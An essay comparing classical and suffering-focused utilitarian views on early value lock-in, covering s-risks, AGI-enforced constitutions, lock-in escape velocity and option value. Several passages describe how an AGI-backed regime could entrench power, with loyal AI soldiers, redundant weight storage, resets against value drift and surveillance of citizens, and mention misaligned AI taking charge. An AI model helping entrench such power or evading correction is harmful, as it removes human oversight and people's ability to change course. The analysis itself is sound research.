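# Should suffering-focused and classical utilitarians both oppose early value lock-in?

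## Two moral views and their shared stake in the long-term future

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of those in power are very unlikely to change, so those values keep shaping the world for as long as civilisation lasts. Some philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or a dictatorship with no likely end, could cause lock-in this century. Many of the people who worry about this are longtermists, who think that the far-future effects of our actions are among the most important things about them. But longtermists disagree about what makes a future good. Some are classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness minus total suffering. Others are suffering-focused and think that preventing suffering comes first. The two groups want different futures, but some longtermists argue that both should oppose early lock-in, which happens before people have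 done much moral reflection.

Longtermism comes in weaker and stronger forms. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that making the distant future go better is among the main moral priorities of the present. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that impact on the far future is the single most important feature of our actions today. Their case starts from the number of people still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, that number is about 10^14, roughly ten thousand times today's population. When they include some chance of space settlement or conscious digital minds, their main estimate of the expected number rises to 10^24.

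Large numbers of future lives would not matter to present decisions if nothing done now could affect them, and most effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that, once it begins, lasts for an extremely long time in expectation. Human extinction is one, and rule by a single regime that has found a way to perpetuate itself might be another. Anyone who can shift the odds between a better and a worse persistent state has an influence that does not fade. This reasoning does not require happiness and suffering to count equally. A future with 10^24 beings could hold a great deal of either, so a person who cares only about suffering has as much reason to be a longtermist as anyone else.

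### How the two views weigh happiness and suffering

Classical utilitarianism puts happiness and suffering on one scale, where each can offset the other. Sotala and Gloor (2017) illustrate this symmetry in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* by suggesting that 10^20 happy lives may be as good as 10^20 miserable lives would be bad. On this view, an empty universe is therefore an enormous waste, and a classical utilitarian may risk, or even accept, astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if there is no other way to get a still larger amount of happiness.

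Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views, and its members disagree about a good deal. What they share, according to Knutsson and Vinding in their general introduction to the subject, is that reducing suffering has a foremost priority, with severe suffering usually the main concern. They add that there is no sharp line around the family. Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, separates three versions that look only at consequences:

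- Pure negative utilitarianism counts suffering and nothing else.
- Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism counts happiness too, but holds that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.
- Negative-leaning utilitarianism allows happiness to outweigh any suffering, at a steep exchange rate.

The pure version conflicts most with ordinary intuitions. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, imagines a choice between a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and no world at all. Pure negative utilitarianism favours no world at all, which Hurka calls absurd. The threshold version avoids this conclusion because a toothache falls well below any plausible threshold. The negative-leaning version also avoids it, because billions of ecstatic lives outweigh a toothache at almost any exchange rate.

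The main argument for suffering-focused views appeals to urgency. Knutsson and Vinding argue that failing to help someone who is starving or being tortured wrongs a victim, but if nobody creates an additional happy person, there is no victim and nothing has gone wrong. A classical utilitarian can grant that emergencies feel different but reply that the feeling reflects our psychology rather than the value at stake.

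People also focus on suffering for other reasons. Some hold that morality is about making people happy and is indifferent to creating more happy people. Others, in the Buddhist and Epicurean traditions, think of happiness as the absence of suffering, so creating more of it has no value of its own. Some are not consequentialists. Knutsson and Vinding cite the Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs, which Ohlsson proposed in 1979: one may not benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death or unbearable suffering. These differences matter for the argument about lock-in because a rule against certain trade-offs and an instruction to minimise total suffering can differ on what one may do to prevent a bad future.

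### Two futures compared

The outcome that suffering-focused longtermists most want to prevent has a name. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is in Sotala and Gloor's definition a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The definition does not require that suffering predominate. They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
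- In a net suffering outcome, at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same holds over everyone who will ever live, and things never get better.

Classical utilitarians want to avoid all three outcomes, but they might accept either of the first two to achieve a larger good. They would avoid only the pan-generational outcome under all circumstances.

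Two imaginary futures illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a civilisation of 10^20 people spreads across the galaxy. Ninety-nine per cent of them are happy and one per cent have terrible lives. In the second, ten billion people live quiet, contented lives on one planet, and none of them suffers significantly. A happy life scores +1 and a terrible life scores −1, and each view then applies its own weights to these scores.

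| View | Vast future | Quiet future | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | +9.8 × 10^19 | +10^10 | Vast |
| Negative-leaning, suffering weighted 10 times | +8.9 × 10^19 | +10^10 | Vast |
| Negative-leaning, suffering weighted 100 times | −10^18 | +10^10 | Quiet |
| Lexical threshold | 10^18 lives past the threshold | None past the threshold | Quiet |
| Pure negative utilitarianism | −10^18 | 0 | Quiet |

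A classical utilitarian would judge the vast future nearly ten billion times better than the quiet one, and the quiet one close to a total loss. On the threshold view, no number of additional happy lives could make up for the terrible ones. On the negative-leaning view, the quiet future is better only if suffering weighs more than 99 times as much as happiness, because the example has 99 happy lives for every terrible one. Tomasik holds that the three versions have roughly the same practical conclusions. That seems right if the weight on suffering is very large, but someone who weights suffering only ten times as heavily as happiness will side with the classical utilitarian here, and probably in many real decisions.

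The scores also depend on how the best happiness compares with the worst suffering, and nobody has a natural unit for that comparison. A classical utilitarian who judged an hour of torture to be a hundred times as intense as an hour of ordinary happiness would score a terrible life at −100, and would then prefer the quiet future without giving suffering any extra moral weight. So part of the disagreement between the two camps may be about what extreme experiences are like rather than how much they matter.

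Lukas Gloor classifies moral views by what they recommend in practice. A view is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. It is upside-focused if it puts great importance on bringing about very good futures, or if good outcomes turn out to be easier to create than bad ones are to prevent. Classical utilitarianism is upside-focused in this sense only because its adherents usually expect the future to offer more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If they came to expect a terrible future that nobody could turn into a good one, the same theory would become downside-focused. Gloor's rough guess is that a view counts as downside-focused once it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating the best kinds of happiness.

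*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, classifies s-risks as a special kind of existential risk, a term that usually covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The pair of futures shows that this classification is a little too neat. The vast future is an s-risk by definition because it contains 10^18 terrible lives, yet a classical utilitarian might see it as largely fulfilling humanity's potential.

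### Baumann's common ground

*Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) argues that the two camps should pay more attention to what they share, even though their verdicts are so far apart. The essay, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, was written for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Longtermists in that movement had disagreed about how valuable it is to prevent human extinction. Baumann names four areas in which almost all of them can agree.

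The first area is better values, which include impartial altruism and concern for future individuals and all sentient beings, including animals and possibly digital minds. The second is compromise instead of conflict, since large wars raise both extinction risk and s-risks. The third is foresight and prudence. Baumann says that longtermists want careful moral reflection to guide the future, rather than economic forces or Darwinian competition. The last is a better political system, and here the essay mentions lock-in directly. Harmful individuals or ideologies might become dominant and permanently entrench a totalitarian power structure, and efforts to prevent that "seem valuable from many perspectives".

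All this is persuasive, but the agreement on values is limited. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian can both endorse impartial concern for all sentient beings, present and future, and still rank the vast and the quiet future in opposite orders. Baumann's list omits how to weigh happiness against suffering, which is what they disagree about. The agreement on reflection is more interesting because it concerns how to decide, and people can share a procedure while hoping for different results.

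Baumann also limits the claim to futures in which civilisation survives. The two camps have long disagreed about whether survival is good in itself, and Baumann concedes in a footnote that preventing extinction serves many value systems but not every suffering-focused one. A simple model shows why the restriction helps. *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. If we treat S simply as the chance that civilisation survives, and each camp estimates F by its own values, then raising F is good on both views. Raising S is good only if F is positive, and for a strongly suffering-focused longtermist F may well be negative. Baumann's common ground therefore concerns F, but the camps may still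 disagree about which changes raise it, and that disagreement is the central issue for lock-in.

Greaves and MacAskill reach a similar result from the other direction. The value of preventing extinction depends on contested views about whether it is good to create happy people. But they argue that, on a wide range of views, it is good to improve lives in a future that will have a large population either way, even if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation.

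The restriction may also be less of a drawback than it was when Baumann wrote. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes how longtermists have shifted their focus towards dangers that would leave humanity alive, above all an extreme concentration of power. In a comment on the essay, William MacAskill gives a probability of under 1 per cent that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and over 50 per cent that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He also reports a survey from a February 2026 meeting, in which participants ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine causes and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence about longtermists in general. Hutchinson is unsure how far the shift is justified,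 and suspects that American politics and the mood of the community partly explain it.

Suffering-focused writers worry about the same danger. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* lists value lock-in among the main reasons to work on AI, whether people use the technology to entrench themselves or lose control of it. The essay's counter-arguments concern how soon such systems will arrive and whether a small group of altruists can steer them, not whether it would be bad for harmful values to dominate the future.

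### The argument in four steps

It is easy to see why both camps should oppose locking in harmful values. The claim that they should oppose early lock-in is broader, since it also covers lock-in by well-meaning people and by members of each camp. Baumann does not argue for a claim that general. The argument for it has the following premises.

1. Early lock-in is possible.
2. Each view expects early lock-in to turn out worse, by its own standards, than a later and more reflective settlement.
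3. Neither view can secure its own preferred lock-in at an acceptable cost and risk.
4. So both views should oppose early lock-in.

Premise 1 is a claim about technology and politics, and some people doubt it. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of attempts to shape the very long run fade, and points to the many people who tried to cause lasting change and failed. But Hutchinson also acknowledges that such intuitions may not be a reliable guide to a world with superhuman AI.

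Premise 2 is about expected outcomes. Nobody knows who would lock in their values, so each camp has to average over the candidates, which include a dictator, a company, an AI system with its own goals, and a well-meaning coalition acting in haste. Each camp then compares that average with what it expects from a slower process. The two camps can disagree about why the early outcomes are worse and about what the later settlement should be.

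Someone who accepts premise 2 could still reply that the average lock-in is bad but their own would be excellent. Premise 3 is meant to block that reply. It rests on practical matters such as how many allies each camp has, how its rivals would respond, and how likely the camp is to be wrong about ethics or to carry out the lock-in badly.

Either premise could hold for one camp and fail for the other. Premise 2 would be false only for the suffering-focused camp if reflection tended to lead people towards the vast future in which one per cent of lives are terrible, while early lock-in would more probably have kept civilisation small and cautious. Premise 3 would be false only for classical utilitarians if the people likely to hold power already had values so close to theirs that classical utilitarians could get most of what they want early, with little conflict or risk of error.

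## What lock-in means and how advanced AI could make it last

In 2020, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, defined lock-in as what happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it by probability instead. Lock-in of some feature of the long-run future happens at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about that feature before and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still at all likely. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. "Likely" here means likely to an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random.

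They are especially concerned about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. They also count cases that are not permanent but last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

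Ord's definition and the probability test differ over a dictator who could change course but never will. Imagine an ageless ruler with total control of the world and a cruel penal code. The ruler could repeal the code tomorrow, so it is odd to call the code almost impossible to change, as Ord's definition requires. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask only how likely repeal is. If their observer gives repeal a 1 per cent chance over the next million years, the code counts as locked in. If the observer gives it a 40 per cent chance, the code is not locked in, though the ruler's hold on power may be. The probability test seems right here, since the people who suffer under the code gain nothing from a power to repeal it that the ruler never uses.

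William MacAskill regards rulers of this kind as central cases of lock-in and calls the probability test the best definition he knows. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he still finds the term awkward. The definition doesn't specify when uncertainty becomes "notable", so there is no clear line between lock-in and the ordinary way in which later history depends on earlier history. The term also suggests a frozen society, but society may keep changing a great deal after the crucial event. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, for example, its system of government might change dramatically over time, and the long-run future might still be better or worse because of which country won. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect has this property if it could easily have failed to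 occur, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

MacAskill's concept is better for forecasting, but it is too broad for people to oppose, since longtermists are themselves trying to have lasting effects on the future. But both camps might oppose the extreme case, in which the range of likely values shrinks drastically.

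Lock-in of one feature of a society can leave others open:

| What is locked in | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone with power shares one religion's values, and so will their successors | Rulers, laws, technology |
| An institution | A world constitution that AI systems enforce | Officeholders, and whatever the text leaves open |
| Who holds power | One ageless ruler | The ruler's values and policies |
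| A procedure for changing values | Society's values can shift only through democratic votes | The values themselves |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection. So someone can oppose value lock-in and still want some institutions to last. But the procedures that allow change are rarely neutral. One that gave votes only to living adult humans would probably bias later decisions against animals and digital minds, whose interests both groups of utilitarians want to count.

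The probability test also has a weakness, which its inventors admit. It does not distinguish a rash leader who imposes a first guess about the ideal society from a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it will probably never change its mind, though it remains willing to. Both have very stable values. The word "early" in "early lock-in" makes this distinction.

### A constitution that AI enforces

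Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme stability feasible, and MacAskill illustrates their argument with an example. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could take four steps.

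1. Align an AGI with the text, so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country, or the hegemon could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many different places.
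4. Reload the original from time to time, and have it check whether the working systems, which change as they learn, still pursue the original goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Storing information reliably is the easy part of making lock-in last. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With eleven copies, it goes wrong about once in two billion. The copies have to be far apart, because an earthquake could damage every copy in one building at once. Storing an AGI would also preserve much more than storing a text, because people could ask the AGI about a technology invented after it was stored, whereas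 nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never saw.

Nobody yet knows how to do the first step reliably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warned in November that companies are not on track to align an AI system good enough to replace their human researchers. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant regime faces an easier problem, because its AGI only has to match humans and the regime can ban rival systems, which lets it use slow and expensive methods. The AGI's values don't have to be exactly right either. A system that mostly shares its makers' values and never hands over power again may look better to them than a long line of human successors. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so failure would not bring back ordinary politics.

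Perfect storage does not guarantee loyalty either, because a working AGI has to learn, and learning may shift its goals, as it does in people. The institution could reset its systems to a tested state, or have less-informed versions supervise better-informed ones. For important decisions, it could run many copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them vote. If an argument repeatedly unsettled the copies, the institution could avoid that argument. It could also halt all philosophy and technological progress, which might let even an incoherent set of values survive. This is troubling because an institution that fears value drift has a reason to suppress the moral reflection that either group of utilitarians would need to discover its own mistakes.

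Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and the argument about loyalty somewhat less certain. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years by stagnating completely. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere. They say much less about whether anyone would build such a society than about whether it is possible.

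A single country could set up such a system at home without first dominating the world, and either come to dominate later or keep a stable share of global power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it, as long as each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify their goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a country could bind itself alone, for example by irrevocably committing to retaliate if attacked with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would do it great harm. A treaty between two countries could spare both the damage of war, so the first very durable lock-in might come from an agreement that seemed sensible to everyone who signed it.

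### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many past rulers wanted their regimes to be permanent, but they failed for reasons that AGI would weaken or remove. One reason is that they died. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg estimates that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, longer life alone would do little to prolong a regime, and the other changes AGI would bring would matter more.

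Revolts often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. A regime with loyal AI soldiers would not have that weakness, and it could assign an AI system to watch every citizen. Foreign rivals ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, but a world government would have none. New technology has also changed people's values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. That source of change would end at technological maturity, when society has invented all the major technologies. A ruler with superintelligent advisers would also make fewer mistakes, and an AI civilisation with its own energy supply could survive the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact.

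MacAskill discusses other technologies that would help values persist. With immortality, the people in power when AGI arrives could still be in power millions of years later. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who chose to die could design their successors. The subjects of a dictatorship after AGI might sincerely love the regime because someone gave them that preference, in which case it would not need to spy on them.

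Free societies could also lock in their values. Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies that choose the values of new minds could stop it, even without a dictator. People might also modify themselves to make their own convictions permanent. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion forever, and social pressure might push ordinary people to make themselves permanently abhor some condemned view.

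Lock-in might not take much deliberate effort. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mathematically models how norms evolve in a population that uses AI often, and highlights a risk of value lock-in when the AI's alignment does not adapt as norms change. A model like this can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not that the lock-in would last for a million years.

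Space settlement could lock in the distribution of power even if no single group ever dominates. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims one first can keep it indefinitely, and later trade would start from that first allocation. If systems were allocated first come, first served, the strongest groups at the time of settlement would permanently hold most of the resources, while an auction would give most of them to the richest. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. The allocation could therefore happen soon after AI has produced an industrial boom.

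### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because a short period of entrenchment grows into an indefinite one. If the periods keep doubling, the first 17 add up to more than a million years.

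If the regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in every period, it has only a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17, and it will almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves each time, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. So for the regime to last, its risk of falling has to shrink with each period, even if the periods get longer. That is plausible while its technology is improving quickly, but less obvious afterwards.

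A group could also begin without knowing what it wants to lock in. It might first secure its own position, fix particular laws later, and settle its values last. The group might then pass the point of no return long before anyone noticed a lock-in. MacAskill thinks a group can probably reach escape velocity already. He suggests that the American founders may have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AGI enforces.

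When lock-in could happen depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasts vary widely. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

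A panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from spring 2026, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the median as 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. This demanding definition explains part of the gap, but the panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

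MacAskill's overall estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. The variance would fall by a third if events this century had a one-in-three chance of settling which it will be and otherwise changed nothing. It would also fall by a third if the odds were certain to move to about 79 to 21, in either direction. The first case resembles a permanent dictatorship that may or may not arise, and the second a lasting tilt toward good or bad that almost any path through the century would produce. MacAskill's estimate fits both cases, and it is a judgement for which he gives no calculation. A suffering-focused reader would also need a separate estimate for suffering, since events could settle how much happiness the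 future contains without settling how much suffering it contains.

### Doubts about feasibility

Many people share Hutchinson's suspicion that the effects of present actions will fade, or wash out. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. The comparison shows only that the world could stop changing later even though it has changed constantly so far. Whether change is slowing down depends on technologies such as advanced AI.

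MacAskill's other reply is to people who think effects wash out, except those of extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50 per cent chance of settling our part of the cosmos. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. So preventing these disasters largely changes which civilisation occupies the future, and the long-run value of preventing them depends on how those civilisations compare. Someone who thinks such comparisons are hopeless should doubt the long-run case for preventing AI takeover as well.

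Competition is a more serious difficulty. Karnofsky argues that this century may be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he accepts that his treatment of lock-in was thin. He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and much of the chaos that frustrates governments, but it would not obviously stop societies from attacking each other.

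The economist Robin Hanson had already made this point in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), on the blog Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky had imagined a society of digital people in a virtual world that resets itself whenever, say, the ruler is about to lose power. Hanson replied that digital people would have to do most of the economy's work. A ruler who kept replacing them with old copies would have workers who knew only an outdated economy, and rivals without such "crazy" costs would win. He allowed exceptions for a world government and for a situation in which defence is much cheaper than attack, and he worries about both.

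In the Overcoming Bias comments, Karnofsky answered that some things can be locked in with little loss of competitiveness, since modern states have differed greatly in ideology and in how they treat their citizens while staying within range of each other economically and militarily. He also suggested that a moderate advantage for defenders, a small number of coordinated powers and a few forms of control that do little to reduce competitiveness could combine to produce a lot of lock-in. Hanson wanted an argument that a world government or a large defensive advantage was likely.

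MacAskill's later essay tries to meet this reasonable demand. He expects AI that speeds up AI research to turn even a small lead into a decisive one, probably leaving one country or alliance far ahead. Hanson has long doubted scenarios like this, but recent evidence counts somewhat against him. Lifland and colleagues report that METR, an AI evaluation group, thinks progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as its long-run pace, and attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But faster progress does not by itself show that one actor will leave the others behind, because several companies may accelerate together.

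Even if competition continues, the future may not stay open. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. For example, early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land. Assadi argues that it is hard to see what could prevent such a future without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage. If each of these has a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, and nothing else could help, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent.

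Competition could also end in a stable equilibrium in which all powerful actors hold the values that won. This would count as global value lock-in under the probability test, even though nobody planned it. The two camps might judge this outcome differently. Assadi mentions an extreme case, due to Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because being conscious does not help them compete. A classical utilitarian would see a universe full of such minds as an enormous waste, while a pure negative utilitarian would find no suffering to object to.

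Hanson also doubts that even a regime without rivals could keep its values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but it rots as programmers adapt it to new uses, until they have to replace it. *Will World Government Rot?* extends the worry to legal systems and empires. These are all complex systems that had to keep adapting. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that people can maintain simple modular things, such as buildings, almost indefinitely by replacing the parts that decay. The stored original in MacAskill's example is similarly simple because nobody edits it, but the armies and factories around it are complex. Rot therefore seems a bigger danger to a regime that keeps growing than to one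 that stagnates, but a stagnant regime survives only if it has no strong competitors.

Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth's civilisation would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so no lock-in would last for ever. Neither camp should find this very reassuring, because a billion years under a terrible regime could contain far more suffering than all of history so far and waste a vast amount of possible happiness.

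These doubts make lock-in less likely, but premise 1 is only that lock-in is possible. To reject it, a sceptic would have to be very confident that no world government, lasting coalition or strong defensive advantage will appear, or that any regime which had one would decay anyway. Hanson does not claim that much confidence. He is more afraid of central powers that regulate competition, because he expects values to converge much faster under them than under competition alone. MacAskill wants a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what to do before taking irreversible steps. Hanson warns that any authority strong enough to hold competition back for that long could also lock in its own values.

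## What option value is and who gets it

Option value is the expected gain from leaving a decision open so that someone can make it later with better information. It is a natural reason to accept premise 2, that each camp should expect less from early lock-in than from waiting, if an early choice is permanent and a later one would be better informed. Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds, and one of their assumptions, that the people who choose later want the same things as the people who wait, matters a great deal for lock-in.

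### The hidden cost of an irreversible choice

The idea of option value comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) criticized studies of pollution damage for treating probabilities as certainties. They considered irreversible choices, such as developing wild land. Building on the land destroys the wilderness for good, but an owner who preserves it this year can still build next year, and can use anything learned in the meantime to decide.

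Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts often replace each uncertain benefit with its average and compare the totals. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions more often than it should, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple model of what the shortcut misses.

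Suppose a road would certainly be worth 10 to a city, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal odds. The forest is worth 9 on average, so an analyst who compares averages will recommend the road. But suppose the council will learn the forest's true value next year and loses nothing by waiting. It can then build the road if the forest is worth 4 and keep the forest if it is worth 14. The city gets 10 in the first case and 14 in the second, an average of 12. Building now would give it only 10, so the city would lose 2 on average, a loss the analyst's comparison leaves out.

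The general formula is:

option value = E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state of the world, *u* is how good the result is, and E is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. Both maxima are over the available actions. The first term is the value of choosing after learning the state, and the second is the value of making the best choice now.

Fisher proves that this difference is never negative for a single decision-maker. Someone who has learned the state can still take the action that looked best beforehand, and will switch only to something better. But the difference can be zero. If the forest were worth either 4 or 9, the road would be the better choice either way, so the council would gain nothing by finding out which.

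Arrow and Fisher called this quantity "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Fisher later dropped the "quasi", and most longtermists omit it too.

### Why a positive option value is not enough

Waiting usually means giving up some benefit. Suppose the road would bring in an extra 5 during its first year. Building now is then worth 15, and waiting is still worth 12. The council would still gain 2 from learning if it waited, but it would miss out on the extra 5, so it should build now.

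Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's investment theory. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if you are going to wait anyway. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to postpone, compared with having to choose now or never. When the road brings in nothing extra in its first year, both are 2. When it brings in 5, quasi-option value is still 2, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 0. Traeger, following earlier work by Mensink and Requate, shows that the two concepts can differ, contrary to Fisher's argument that they are equivalent.

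Traeger also gives a decision rule, under which acting now is right if its advantage over never acting is larger than the advantage of waiting over never acting. For the road that brings in an extra 5, the advantage of building now is 6 (15 against 9 for the forest). The advantage of waiting is 3. Learning accounts for 2 of this, and the mere possibility of building next year accounts for 1, even if the council learns nothing, since the road is worth 10 and the forest only 9 on average. Building now is therefore right in this case.

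So an opponent of early lock-in needs more than the claim that open options have some value. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, describes an argument its author often hears, that we should hold off on an irreversible action if we could still take it later, even if it would be right to act were this our only chance. This argument leaves out the downsides of delay and assumes that "we" will be the ones who decide later.

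A city council can easily meet the conditions behind the formula, but a civilisation would find it much harder. One condition is that somebody learns something relevant. The OECD's account of quasi-option value includes the opportunity to gather new information, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Another is that the choice stays open. Fisher points out that neither of these conditions is useful without the other, because waiting helps only those who will learn more and can still change course.

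The later chooser must also act on what they learn, and judge the results by the same standard as the person who waited. Economists rarely need to discuss this condition because they build it into their models. The same *u* appears in both terms of the formula, as if one council with fixed preferences made both decisions. A decision about the values that will govern the long-term future could take generations, and the people or AI systems that make it may have aims quite different from those of anyone alive now.

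### When someone else will choose

Suppose a landowner loves an old wood, but the heirs would probably fell it for timber. The heirs will know more about the wood than the owner does, including its rare species and the price of oak, but they will use that knowledge to decide when to cut. The owner may be wise to put a permanent legal covenant on the wood if possible, even though this removes every option the heirs would have had.

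The formula's second term stays the same, since it is still the best the owner can do now. The first term becomes the average value, by the owner's standard, of whatever the heirs will choose in each state. This is no longer a maximum by that standard, so Fisher's proof does not apply and the difference can be negative.

Magnus Vinding, a suffering-focused writer who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Baumann, observed that option value "also entails option disvalue", such as the option of losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. He was commenting on a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, which is about whether option value is a good reason to prevent human extinction, but his point applies to lock-in as well. A terrible option is harmless to a single wise chooser, who will not take it. But other people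 might take it or stumble into it, and then it would have been better to close it off.

Tomasik wrote in a comment that the option value argument works best when one's own options stay open. Humanity as a whole is a very different agent, and Tomasik does not trust it to make the same choices and expects it to do "often the exact opposite". Tomasik compares humanity to a group of AI systems that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. Their reflection would offer little reassurance to anyone who cares about anything else.

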